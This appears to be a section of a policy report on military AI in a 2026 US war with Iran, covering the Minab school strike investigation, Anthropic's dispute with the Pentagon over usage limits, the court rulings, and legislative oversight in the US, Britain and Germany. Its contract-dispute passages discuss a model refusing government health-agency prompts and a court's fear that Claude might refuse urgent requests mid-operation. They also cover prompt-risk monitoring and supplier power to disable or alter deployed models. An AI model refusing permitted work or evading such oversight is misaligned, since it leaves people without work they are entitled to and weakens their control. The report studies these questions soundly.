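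Combining many sources gives little protection against this kind of error. If five displays all take a building's label from one database, their agreement adds no evidence that the label is correct. Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven a function that searches the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already found anomalies. If the function had existed in February, it might have detected the school in recent satellite images, but it could not have found the analyst's 2019 remarks unless someone had connected the two systems.

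### The investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated data might be the cause. Two days later Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom. That gave the investigator some independence, but Cooper, whose command had carried out the strike, ordered the investigation.

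Public progress has been slow since then. CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July the senators asked for the complete, unredacted investigation. By September the officials were saying that the report had been nearly finished for several months. In October Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold it until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. As of 22 November the department had not stated the cause, according to a Russian news site's summary of reporting by The Atlantic.

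The Pentagon has handled another investigation from the same war differently. In mid-November the Army briefed at least three bereaved families on its inquiry into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. The Army's report is also unpublished, and some of the families were dissatisfied, but the briefings at least showed that the Army could explain its findings to those affected without releasing every secret.

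Congress has had trouble checking for itself. In March, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon not to support lawmakers' trips to the region without his approval, and in October the department refused two senators, one from each party, access to a base in Qatar, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Limits Congressional Oversight of Iran War* (2026), which relays American reporting. Democrats won both houses in November, so they will be able to open their own investigations, as The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure* notes. Courts are less likely to obtain the records. A Tehran court heard the families' case in November, but the United States sent no lawyer and submitted no defence, according to the Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*.

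### The records an investigator would need

Kreps's proposal to log every AI recommendation would help here, but the recommendation alone would not show an investigator whether the cause was bad data, a faulty model or a careless review. To determine that, the investigator would need at least the following.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The full history of the school's database entry | Who classed it as military, and when anyone last checked |
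| A copy of the data in Maven when planners made the list | Whether recent images or the 2019 remarks had reached the software |
| The version, inputs and outputs of each model | Whether a model misread an image, omitted a warning or raised the target's priority |
| A log of what each reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether anybody saw evidence of a school |
| Approvals, with names, times and legal advice | Who could have stopped the strike, and what they knew |

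With these records, investigators could restore the February software and run it again on the February data. If the software passed on the military label, as designed, the fault lay in the data and the lack of a check. If the images showed a playground and the vision model classified it as a parade ground, the fault lay in the model. If a warning appeared on the screen and an officer approved the target anyway, the officer made the mistake. Several of these failures could have happened together.

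A rerun is less informative for a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time. If the model mentioned a school in 60 out of 100 reruns, investigators would still not know which answer the planner had read, so they need the original text. Palantir has changed Maven since the strike and the Pentagon intends to replace Claude, so a rerun will be impossible if nobody kept the February versions. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it kept them.

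### The staff who might have checked

The Pentagon once had specialists who mapped schools, hospitals and homes around possible targets, estimated how many civilians would be present, and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration drew up a plan to reduce civilian harm and placed staff in the military commands. Congress created a dedicated office for this work in 2022.

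Hegseth dismantled most of these teams after he took office in 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times, he cut several of them by roughly 90%, leaving fewer than 20 people in all, and reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one. Congress had created the office, but he removed most of its staff. None of the remaining civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning.

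A review might not have saved the school, but the case that it could have is fairly strong. The school was on public maps, and much of the target set had existed for months or years. Ten people working ten-hour days could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in ten days, before the war began and without delaying any aircraft. One person would have needed 100 days. Speed in the final week therefore explains only part of the failure.

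The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 includes a warning about over-reliance on AI. The warning addresses the attitude that officials described at Centcom, but it does not provide people to do the checking. Cooper has told Congress that Centcom is working to improve its protection of civilians, and the command held a symposium on the subject in October.

### Did speed change the war?

American planners hoped to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, one of the Washington Post's sources believed that using Maven and Claude together had reduced Iran's ability to strike back by turning weeks of planning into "real-time operations". By 6 April US forces had damaged or destroyed more than 155 Iranian vessels, and Israeli missiles had killed the supreme leader. Iran's retaliation might have been worse if more of its launchers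 and headquarters had survived the first day.

The Iranian barrage of the opening hours was still severe. The Army's report on the attack in Kuwait calls it "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II", though American and allied defences intercepted most of it. In November Iran was still partly blocking the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump was considering new strikes to stop it from rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes. This evidence suggests that faster targeting raised the tempo of the war but did not bring the quick paralysis that planners wanted. Even the effect on tempo is uncertain, because Caine's account suggests that people had chosen many of the first day's targets long before.

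The software also did not make the attack much cheaper. If Maven did the work of 2,000 planners, at an assumed $200,000 each a year, it would save $400 million a year, less than 1% of the $48 billion that the Pentagon estimates it spent on operations and munitions. Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio would hardly change. The greater danger may be that governments believe AI can disable an enemy in a day, even though Iran fought on. A leader who believes this has a reason to strike first in a crisis, as the general staffs of 1914 thought they had.

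## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract limits

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and military planners used Claude in the war. Two courts have since ruled on the government's response to Anthropic's refusal, and they reached opposite results under different laws.

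### What a usage policy can do

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies accepted a usage policy, the part of a contract that lists what customers may not do with a product. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the policy's terms. They were looser than Anthropic's commercial terms and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always included the two limits.

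The limits were set by contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A supplier can usually end a contract or sue if a customer breaks a usage policy, but Anthropic would first have to find out about the breach, which is difficult because much of the work is secret.

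A supplier can also influence how its model is used through training, because a model trained to decline certain requests may decline them wherever it runs. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The government later used this incident as evidence against Anthropic.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

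In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons may become critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly political. Agencies can already buy records of Americans'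 movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but insisted that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

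Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for this ban. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

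### Two laws, two rulings

A supply chain risk designation allows the defence secretary to keep a company's products out of sensitive military systems. Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged him in two courts on 9 March.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
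| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First order | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

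Congress passed the 2010 law because it worried that a globalised computer industry left military networks open to attack, for example through malicious code in components. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Before using the law, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he considered.

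The two courts had to decide whether the designations fitted the laws, whether officials had followed the required procedures, and whether the government had punished a company for its opinions. They did not have to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise, or whether the Pentagon must keep buying Claude. The department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the change.

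In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not contest Anthropic's evidence that this is impossible, but argued that it could no longer trust the company to supply sound models in future. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it, and that many other suppliers could also try to hide something in an update. She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond.

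The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it thought the financial risk to one company was outweighed by the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 law as covering such a risk even if the supplier means no harm. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, according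 to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The majority's worry about training is serious, because a model could refuse an urgent request without anyone at the company acting. But the evidence was thin. The refusals at the health agency came from the commercial version of Claude. The court also relied on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. The only support for that claim in the California record is a remark by an unnamed executive to a software company that works with the Pentagon, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

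Tests can also reduce this risk. By the rule given earlier for flawless trials, about 30,000 realistic prompts without a refusal would show that Claude Gov refuses fewer than one request in 10,000. Running that many text prompts is feasible, although they cannot cover every situation that might arise in a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so Rao's point supports testing all of them and only weakly supports excluding Claude alone.

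On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The ruling may affect other companies, because the government could now use the 2018 law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases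 since 2018.

Anthropic won in one court but did not regain its place as a Pentagon supplier. Contractors must still remove Claude from their work for the department when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Some parts of the government have been keener to work with the company. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, was starting to use a newer Anthropic model called Mythos.

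### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Excerpts it later published allow the department to use the model for all lawful purposes, but not to let it independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans inside the United States. It also said it would run the model only on cloud servers, keep its own safety software in place and have staff with security clearances follow the work.

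Less is public about the other companies. According to press reports, xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work in February, with no published exceptions. Google reportedly agreed in April to let its model be used for any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly states that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. None of the companies has published its full contract.

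OpenAI's clause on weapons depends on policies such as Directive 3000.09, so it appears to add little to what the Pentagon's policy already forbids. Anthropic's limit would have applied even to a weapon that three senior officials had approved. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to the policies in force at signing. If that reading is wrong, the Pentagon could loosen OpenAI's limit by revising the directive.

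In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he later apologised for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Yet a company that runs the model on servers it controls can use technical safeguards to record or block forbidden requests, at least for as long as the government lets it keep that control. Anthropic's usage policy could not do this.

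### The supplier clauses of Memorandum 11

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, addresses that control. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The concern is reasonable, since no army wants a supplier to be able to do to its troops what SpaceX did to Russian drone crews. Claude Gov seems to have met this requirement before the memorandum was issued, since Anthropic could not access a model once it was deployed.

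A second clause requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, including those that work only as subcontractors. Agencies can end a contract "for default", when the supplier has failed in its duties, or "for convenience", when it has done nothing wrong. In the second case, the government normally pays for work already done. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

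The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern. It also does not expressly forbid usage limits, although lawyers writing for Mondaq interpret it as aimed at companies that want them. A supplier could argue that a contractual limit does not affect how well the system works. But the agencies apply the clause, and a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would probably rather drop a limit than test that argument.

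Taking control away from suppliers also creates a safety risk. If a company discovers that a deployed model sometimes gives dangerously wrong answers, it must get approval before correcting the fault. Requiring approval first may be right in combat, because a sudden change could do more harm than the fault. The delay will be short only if somebody in the department has the authority and technical knowledge to approve a repair quickly.

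Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who may decide what it is used for. He thinks Congress should set the limits on its use.

### Who can check what the model does?

Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model tends to fail, while the Pentagon knows what its staff ask and how they use the answers. Many failures would be hard to explain without both kinds of knowledge. For example, a model might summarise single reports well but omit warnings when an analyst pastes in forty at once. Anthropic would not know that anyone was using the model that way, and the Pentagon might blame the analyst.

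Information currently passes between the Pentagon and Anthropic only when the Pentagon chooses to share it. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and can only respond to feedback. The testers' independence from Anthropic is a strength, but they may miss weaknesses that its engineers would know to look for.

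Asking business partners is one of the few ways a supplier can learn how the armed forces are using its model. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's questioning about an operation among the reasons to distrust the company, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.

The Pentagon could give suppliers more knowledge without giving them control by keeping complete logs and letting their engineers with security clearances examine failures. The engineers would report to the independent test office or the inspector general. They could not stop or alter anything, so the arrangement should be compatible with Memorandum 11. However, the reduced test office may not have auditors with time to read the reports.

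### Private limits on public force

The government's case rests on democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not a company's chief executive. A company's rules may reflect its founders' morals or its investors' fears, and if five suppliers wrote five sets of limits, a commander might have to work out during a battle which of them applied. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology on which a mission depends. The argument is stronger because few companies make the best models. An army can easily replace a supplier of boots, but if only three companies make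 a sufficiently capable model, a refusal by one leaves only two alternatives.

In Anthropic's defence, a company in a free economy can normally decline to sell, and manufacturers routinely say what their products cannot safely do. An engine maker, for example, can set a maximum temperature without taking over the air force's decisions. Anthropic's limits covered two broad kinds of use, declared in advance, and Lin found no evidence that it sought any other role in operational decisions. Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. A weapon can also be lawful but so unreliable that it endangers its own side more than the enemy, and the Pentagon itself writes much of the policy that determines which uses are permitted.

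These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. Anthropic's argument supports a right to refuse a sale, but not a right to remain a supplier. The government's argument supports buying from someone else, which Anthropic accepted, but it does not show that the government needed to drive the company out of unrelated business. The arguments do conflict over whether the government should be able to force a company to supply it. If the government had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had to provide Claude for purposes its engineers considered unsafe.

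The product-safety argument is also much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. An AI developer has expertise on how often its model makes mistakes, but Amodei's main complaint about surveillance was that the law had not kept up with technology. That is a political judgement, which elected legislators are better placed to make. Even on weapons, a limit based on reliability should end when the model becomes reliable enough, and Amodei did not set a standard for that in his statement.

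### If rivals' suppliers set no limits

Nobody has measured how these limits affect the offence-defence balance. The effect so far is probably small, since no frontier model is publicly known to be inside an American autonomous weapon. Anthropic's terms allowed operational planning and offensive cyber work, both of which can help an attacker. Close-in defensive guns need fast, specialised software more than a large language model, so losing Claude would hardly weaken them. The limit on surveillance of Americans has little to do with the balance between armies.

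Any future effect would depend on what other suppliers do. In a hypothetical example, the best model completes 90% of simulated drone missions and the second best completes 87%. If only the maker of the best model refuses to supply it, the armed forces' completion rate falls by three percentage points. If every leading company refuses and the government has to use a model that completes 60%, the rate falls by 30 points. A limit therefore restrains an army very little if only one company sets it, but could restrain it a great deal if the whole industry shared it. The objection to unelected control is also strongest when the whole industry shares a limit.

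If Chinese developers had no such limits, or could not enforce them against their government, a shared American limit might give China an advantage. Memorandum 11 similarly asserts that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, but gives no examples. The advantage would exist only if the forbidden weapons worked. Amodei claims they do not yet work well enough, and an army that fielded them too early could shoot down its own aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. According to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026), former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

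Open-weight models weaken supplier limits further, because anyone can download and run them and the developer has no practical way to stop an army from doing so.

A supplier's limit can also do little to reassure a rival, because other governments cannot read most of these contracts and the Pentagon can change suppliers far more quickly than it can replace ships or missiles. When Anthropic refused to remove its two limits, Trump gave the Pentagon six months to find a substitute.

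## Legislatures: the US defence bill for 2027 and parliamentary control in Europe

A law binds the armed forces whichever company's model they use, whereas a supplier's limits stop applying when they switch to another supplier. Congress usually makes such law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and authorises spending for a year. It has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members attach proposals that might never pass alone. The bill for the 2027 financial year, which Congress had not enacted as of early December 2026, could turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law.

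### What a legislature can do

A statute is a legislature's strongest tool because only another statute can undo it, which takes a majority in a public vote in both houses. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself. Rivals may therefore find a limit more reassuring if it is set by statute, although nobody abroad can see whether the armed forces obey it.

Congress can get faster results by holding some money back until the Pentagon complies with an instruction. It authorises programmes in the NDAA and pays for them in separate spending bills. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate version in particular restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This puts pressure on senior officials without taking weapons away from troops. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would also withhold funds until there is an independent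 analysis of missile defence in space, but another clause would end GAO's duty to review missile-defence programmes.

Congress can also slow a project by leaving its funding unsettled. The start-up money for Autonomous Warfare Command was to come from a separate spending bill whose passage was in doubt, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). The administration wanted $53.6 billion for drone production from the same bill. Senate appropriators instead put $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them into the ordinary budget, including $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Funding choices like these affect attack and defence more directly than most rules on AI do.

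Legislators can also demand reports, question officials at hearings and, in the US Senate, refuse to confirm senior appointments. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice to lead the new command by 7 January 2027. Appointing a four-star officer requires the Senate's consent, so senators could use the confirmation hearing to ask who will test the command's drones.

### The AI rules in the two bills

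The House and Senate texts both encourage the Pentagon to use more AI. They differ mainly in how much discretion they give it.

| Subject | House text | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon must update its policy within a year and identify the commanders responsible for each use of force | The law itself sets standards for human judgement, supervision, testing and record-keeping |
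| Failures | A programme to track and repair AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Faster adoption | A framework for deploying new models rapidly | A department-wide system for using AI agents |

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former navy pilot, proposed the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". He put it in the title of a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), and then had a version added to the NDAA. The committee's AI text mostly follows another bill, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association. The Republican majority accepted the text into the draft, which would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the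 use of force.

The amendment forbids lethal force only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the directive's standard and lets some weapons choose their targets. Its main effect would be to stop the Pentagon from dropping that standard by itself. Press accounts make the amendment sound stricter. The headline of Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) calls it a ban, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that it would prevent the removal of humans from the "kill chain". On surveillance, the text comes closer to what Anthropic wanted, since it would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

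Other clauses, which could have more practical effect, would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. An anti-drone gun wired to a control room easily meets these conditions, but a loitering munition that has lost its radio link may not, unless the Pentagon counts a timer that makes it crash as a way to shut it down. On a strict reading, the rule would restrict long-range attack more than close defence. This is an inference from descriptions of the bill, and the final wording could remove the effect.

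The text also requires records of the data and logic behind each target selection. If the requirement covers decision-support software such as Maven, the armed forces would have to keep some of the evidence needed for an investigation like the one into the Minab strike.

The Senate would write the directive's senior reviews into law, along with criteria for testing. The independent test office would have to ensure that systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt. But the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so the office could do little of this work unless Congress also paid for the staff. A proposal by a House Armed Services subcommittee could help reduce the backlog by listing test facilities across the country and allowing new regional test centres.

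The Senate text does not address the directive's waiver for urgent military need (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Without the waiver, a commander who suddenly needed an unreviewed autonomous weapon might have to wait for three officials or for Congress. But if the waiver survived unchanged, the deputy secretary could still skip the reviews that Congress had just made law.

In the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), Coons and Reed accept that China and Russia are moving quickly, but argue that "speed must be matched with care". One objection is that technical rules in a statute go out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to revisit them. But such rules would reassure a rival less than permanent ones, because they could lapse without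 a vote.

### Why the bill stalled

The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version. The vote to begin debate was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. They objected mainly to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Kelly had already voted against the bill in committee, although it contained his amendment, because he did not want to give the administration "another blank check". An AI rule attached to a must-pass defence bill can therefore be held up by disputes over other defence issues.

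In late November negotiators were still working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. A government funding deadline of 11 December left them few working days. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy and spending bills to be settled together. No compromise has been published, so people outside the negotiations don't know whether Kelly's language has survived. Incident reporting perhaps has the best chance of surviving because both chambers propose it and the House kept it in the version it passed.

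The new drone command is less certain to win approval from Congress. The Senate committee's bill would authorise it, but the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee signalled in early December that it might run into trouble, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

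### Reports on autonomous weapons

Earlier defence acts let the Pentagon decide the content of Directive 3000.09 but required it to tell Congress how it applies the policy. Basumallik and colleagues describe how these reporting requirements grew over three years.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
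| 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any under a waiver | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026 | Each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | In writing within 30 days |

It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has delivered the annual reports or sent any notice of a waiver. If it sent no notice, that may be because the deputy secretary granted no waiver. Only members of the committees may be able to tell whether Hegseth updated the directive by the deadline of 3 September. If he did, the 2024 duty required him to give them an explanation by early October. If they heard nothing, he either missed the deadline or broke the law by not explaining the update.

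The reporting duties also leave a gap when a waiver is extended. If the Pentagon grants a waiver that it expects to last six months and then extends it for two years, it must notify Congress of the original waiver, but nothing in the 2026 act clearly requires a second notice. The annual report may also omit a waiver from an earlier year. The weapon could then stay in service without review while the committees believe that the waiver has ended.

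Annual reports work better for ships than for software, which changes more often. The airfield gun from the earlier example, updated every three weeks, would go through about 17 new versions between reports. The 2026 act has a similar problem with other AI. It orders a team of officials to devise a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the major systems by January 2028. These deadlines are slow compared with the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models. The requirement to assess major systems also covers only those with at least 500 users a year. It could therefore exclude a specialised program used by a targeting cell of 20 people, even if the program's mistakes were far more dangerous than those of an office assistant with 100,000 users.

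The same act requires a committee of senior officials to report by 31 January 2027 on how the department will govern much more advanced AI. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. As of 30 June, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline.

### Getting the facts

Secrecy is the oldest obstacle. Waiver notices must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, but details of a weapon's performance are usually classified. Members can read these details in secure rooms but cannot bring an outside engineer to explain them. If they find something alarming, they may be unable to tell the public what it is.

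Congress also has few people who could judge the technical evidence. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money, and now relies largely on committee staff, the Congressional Research Service and GAO. GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, but it also covers fields such as medicine and energy. An aide who handles drones, satellites and cyber security is unlikely to notice that 30 test flights are too few to show how often rare failures happen.

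Companies that build the systems could fill some of the gaps, but a November 2026 instruction requires contractors to involve the White House when Congress asks them for information. The administration has a legitimate interest in preventing accidental disclosure of secrets, but the requirement could also delay awkward answers or let officials influence them. Its effect will depend on how quickly the White House responds and whether contractors start to avoid Congress's questions.

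A committee can respond to obstruction by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to supply documents or testify. In practice, the majority party controls subpoenas and hearings. Democrats take over the committees of both houses in January 2027, so they will decide whom to call.

### Britain: questions without a vote

British ministers can buy a weapon or change the policy on its use without a vote in Parliament. The House of Commons approves the defence budget as a whole, and last rejected any spending estimate in 1919. Parliament's influence comes mostly from questions, debates and committee reports.

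A special committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, conducted the most thorough British inquiry and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It found that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI. It recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a system's life and give Parliament enough information to examine the policy. The committee accepted that some facts must stay secret but warned against using secrecy to avoid accountability.

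The government replied in February 2024 and declined to adopt a definition. It repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Without a definition, Parliament cannot easily tell whether a particular drone counts as fully autonomous. The Lords had appointed the committee only for this inquiry, so it no longer existed and could not press the government further.

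The defence ministry did tighten its own rules in November 2024, when it published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. The Lords inquiry may have encouraged this, but the ministry had already promised such guidance. The rules give Parliament no part in approving a system.

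British ministers have long held that weapons which select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", wording about as flexible as the Pentagon's. In 2026 the press reported that the Ministry of Defence was reconsidering its position on AI that selects targets. The ministry could change its position without legislation. No British statute imposes a duty like the American one to explain a new policy to legislators within 30 days, so Members of Parliament might learn of a change from a newspaper, as they did of the review.

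### Germany: a vote on each large contract

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, has more direct control over both arms purchases and military deployments. Since 1981 the government has had to submit defence contracts worth more than €25 million (originally 50 million marks) to the budget committee before signing them. The committee can reject or postpone a contract, or attach conditions to it. The Bundestag must also consent before German troops take part in armed operations abroad, a requirement that the Constitutional Court established in 1994.

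In February 2026 the budget committee approved the first large orders of loitering munitions, from the German companies Helsing and Stark. According to press reports, the orders were worth roughly €270 million each, under framework agreements that could have grown to more than €4 billion in total. Members reportedly capped each agreement at €1 billion and required the ministry to return to the committee before ordering much more. This let the army receive its first munitions without a long delay, while the committee kept some leverage in case they performed badly.

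The condition will improve the weapons only if members ask for the right evidence. Much of the public debate was about the cost and the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. A budget committee is well placed to ask about these, but less able to find out whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor in snow. It also has little time for each contract. At one meeting in December 2025, the committee approved about 30 contracts worth roughly €50 billion in total.

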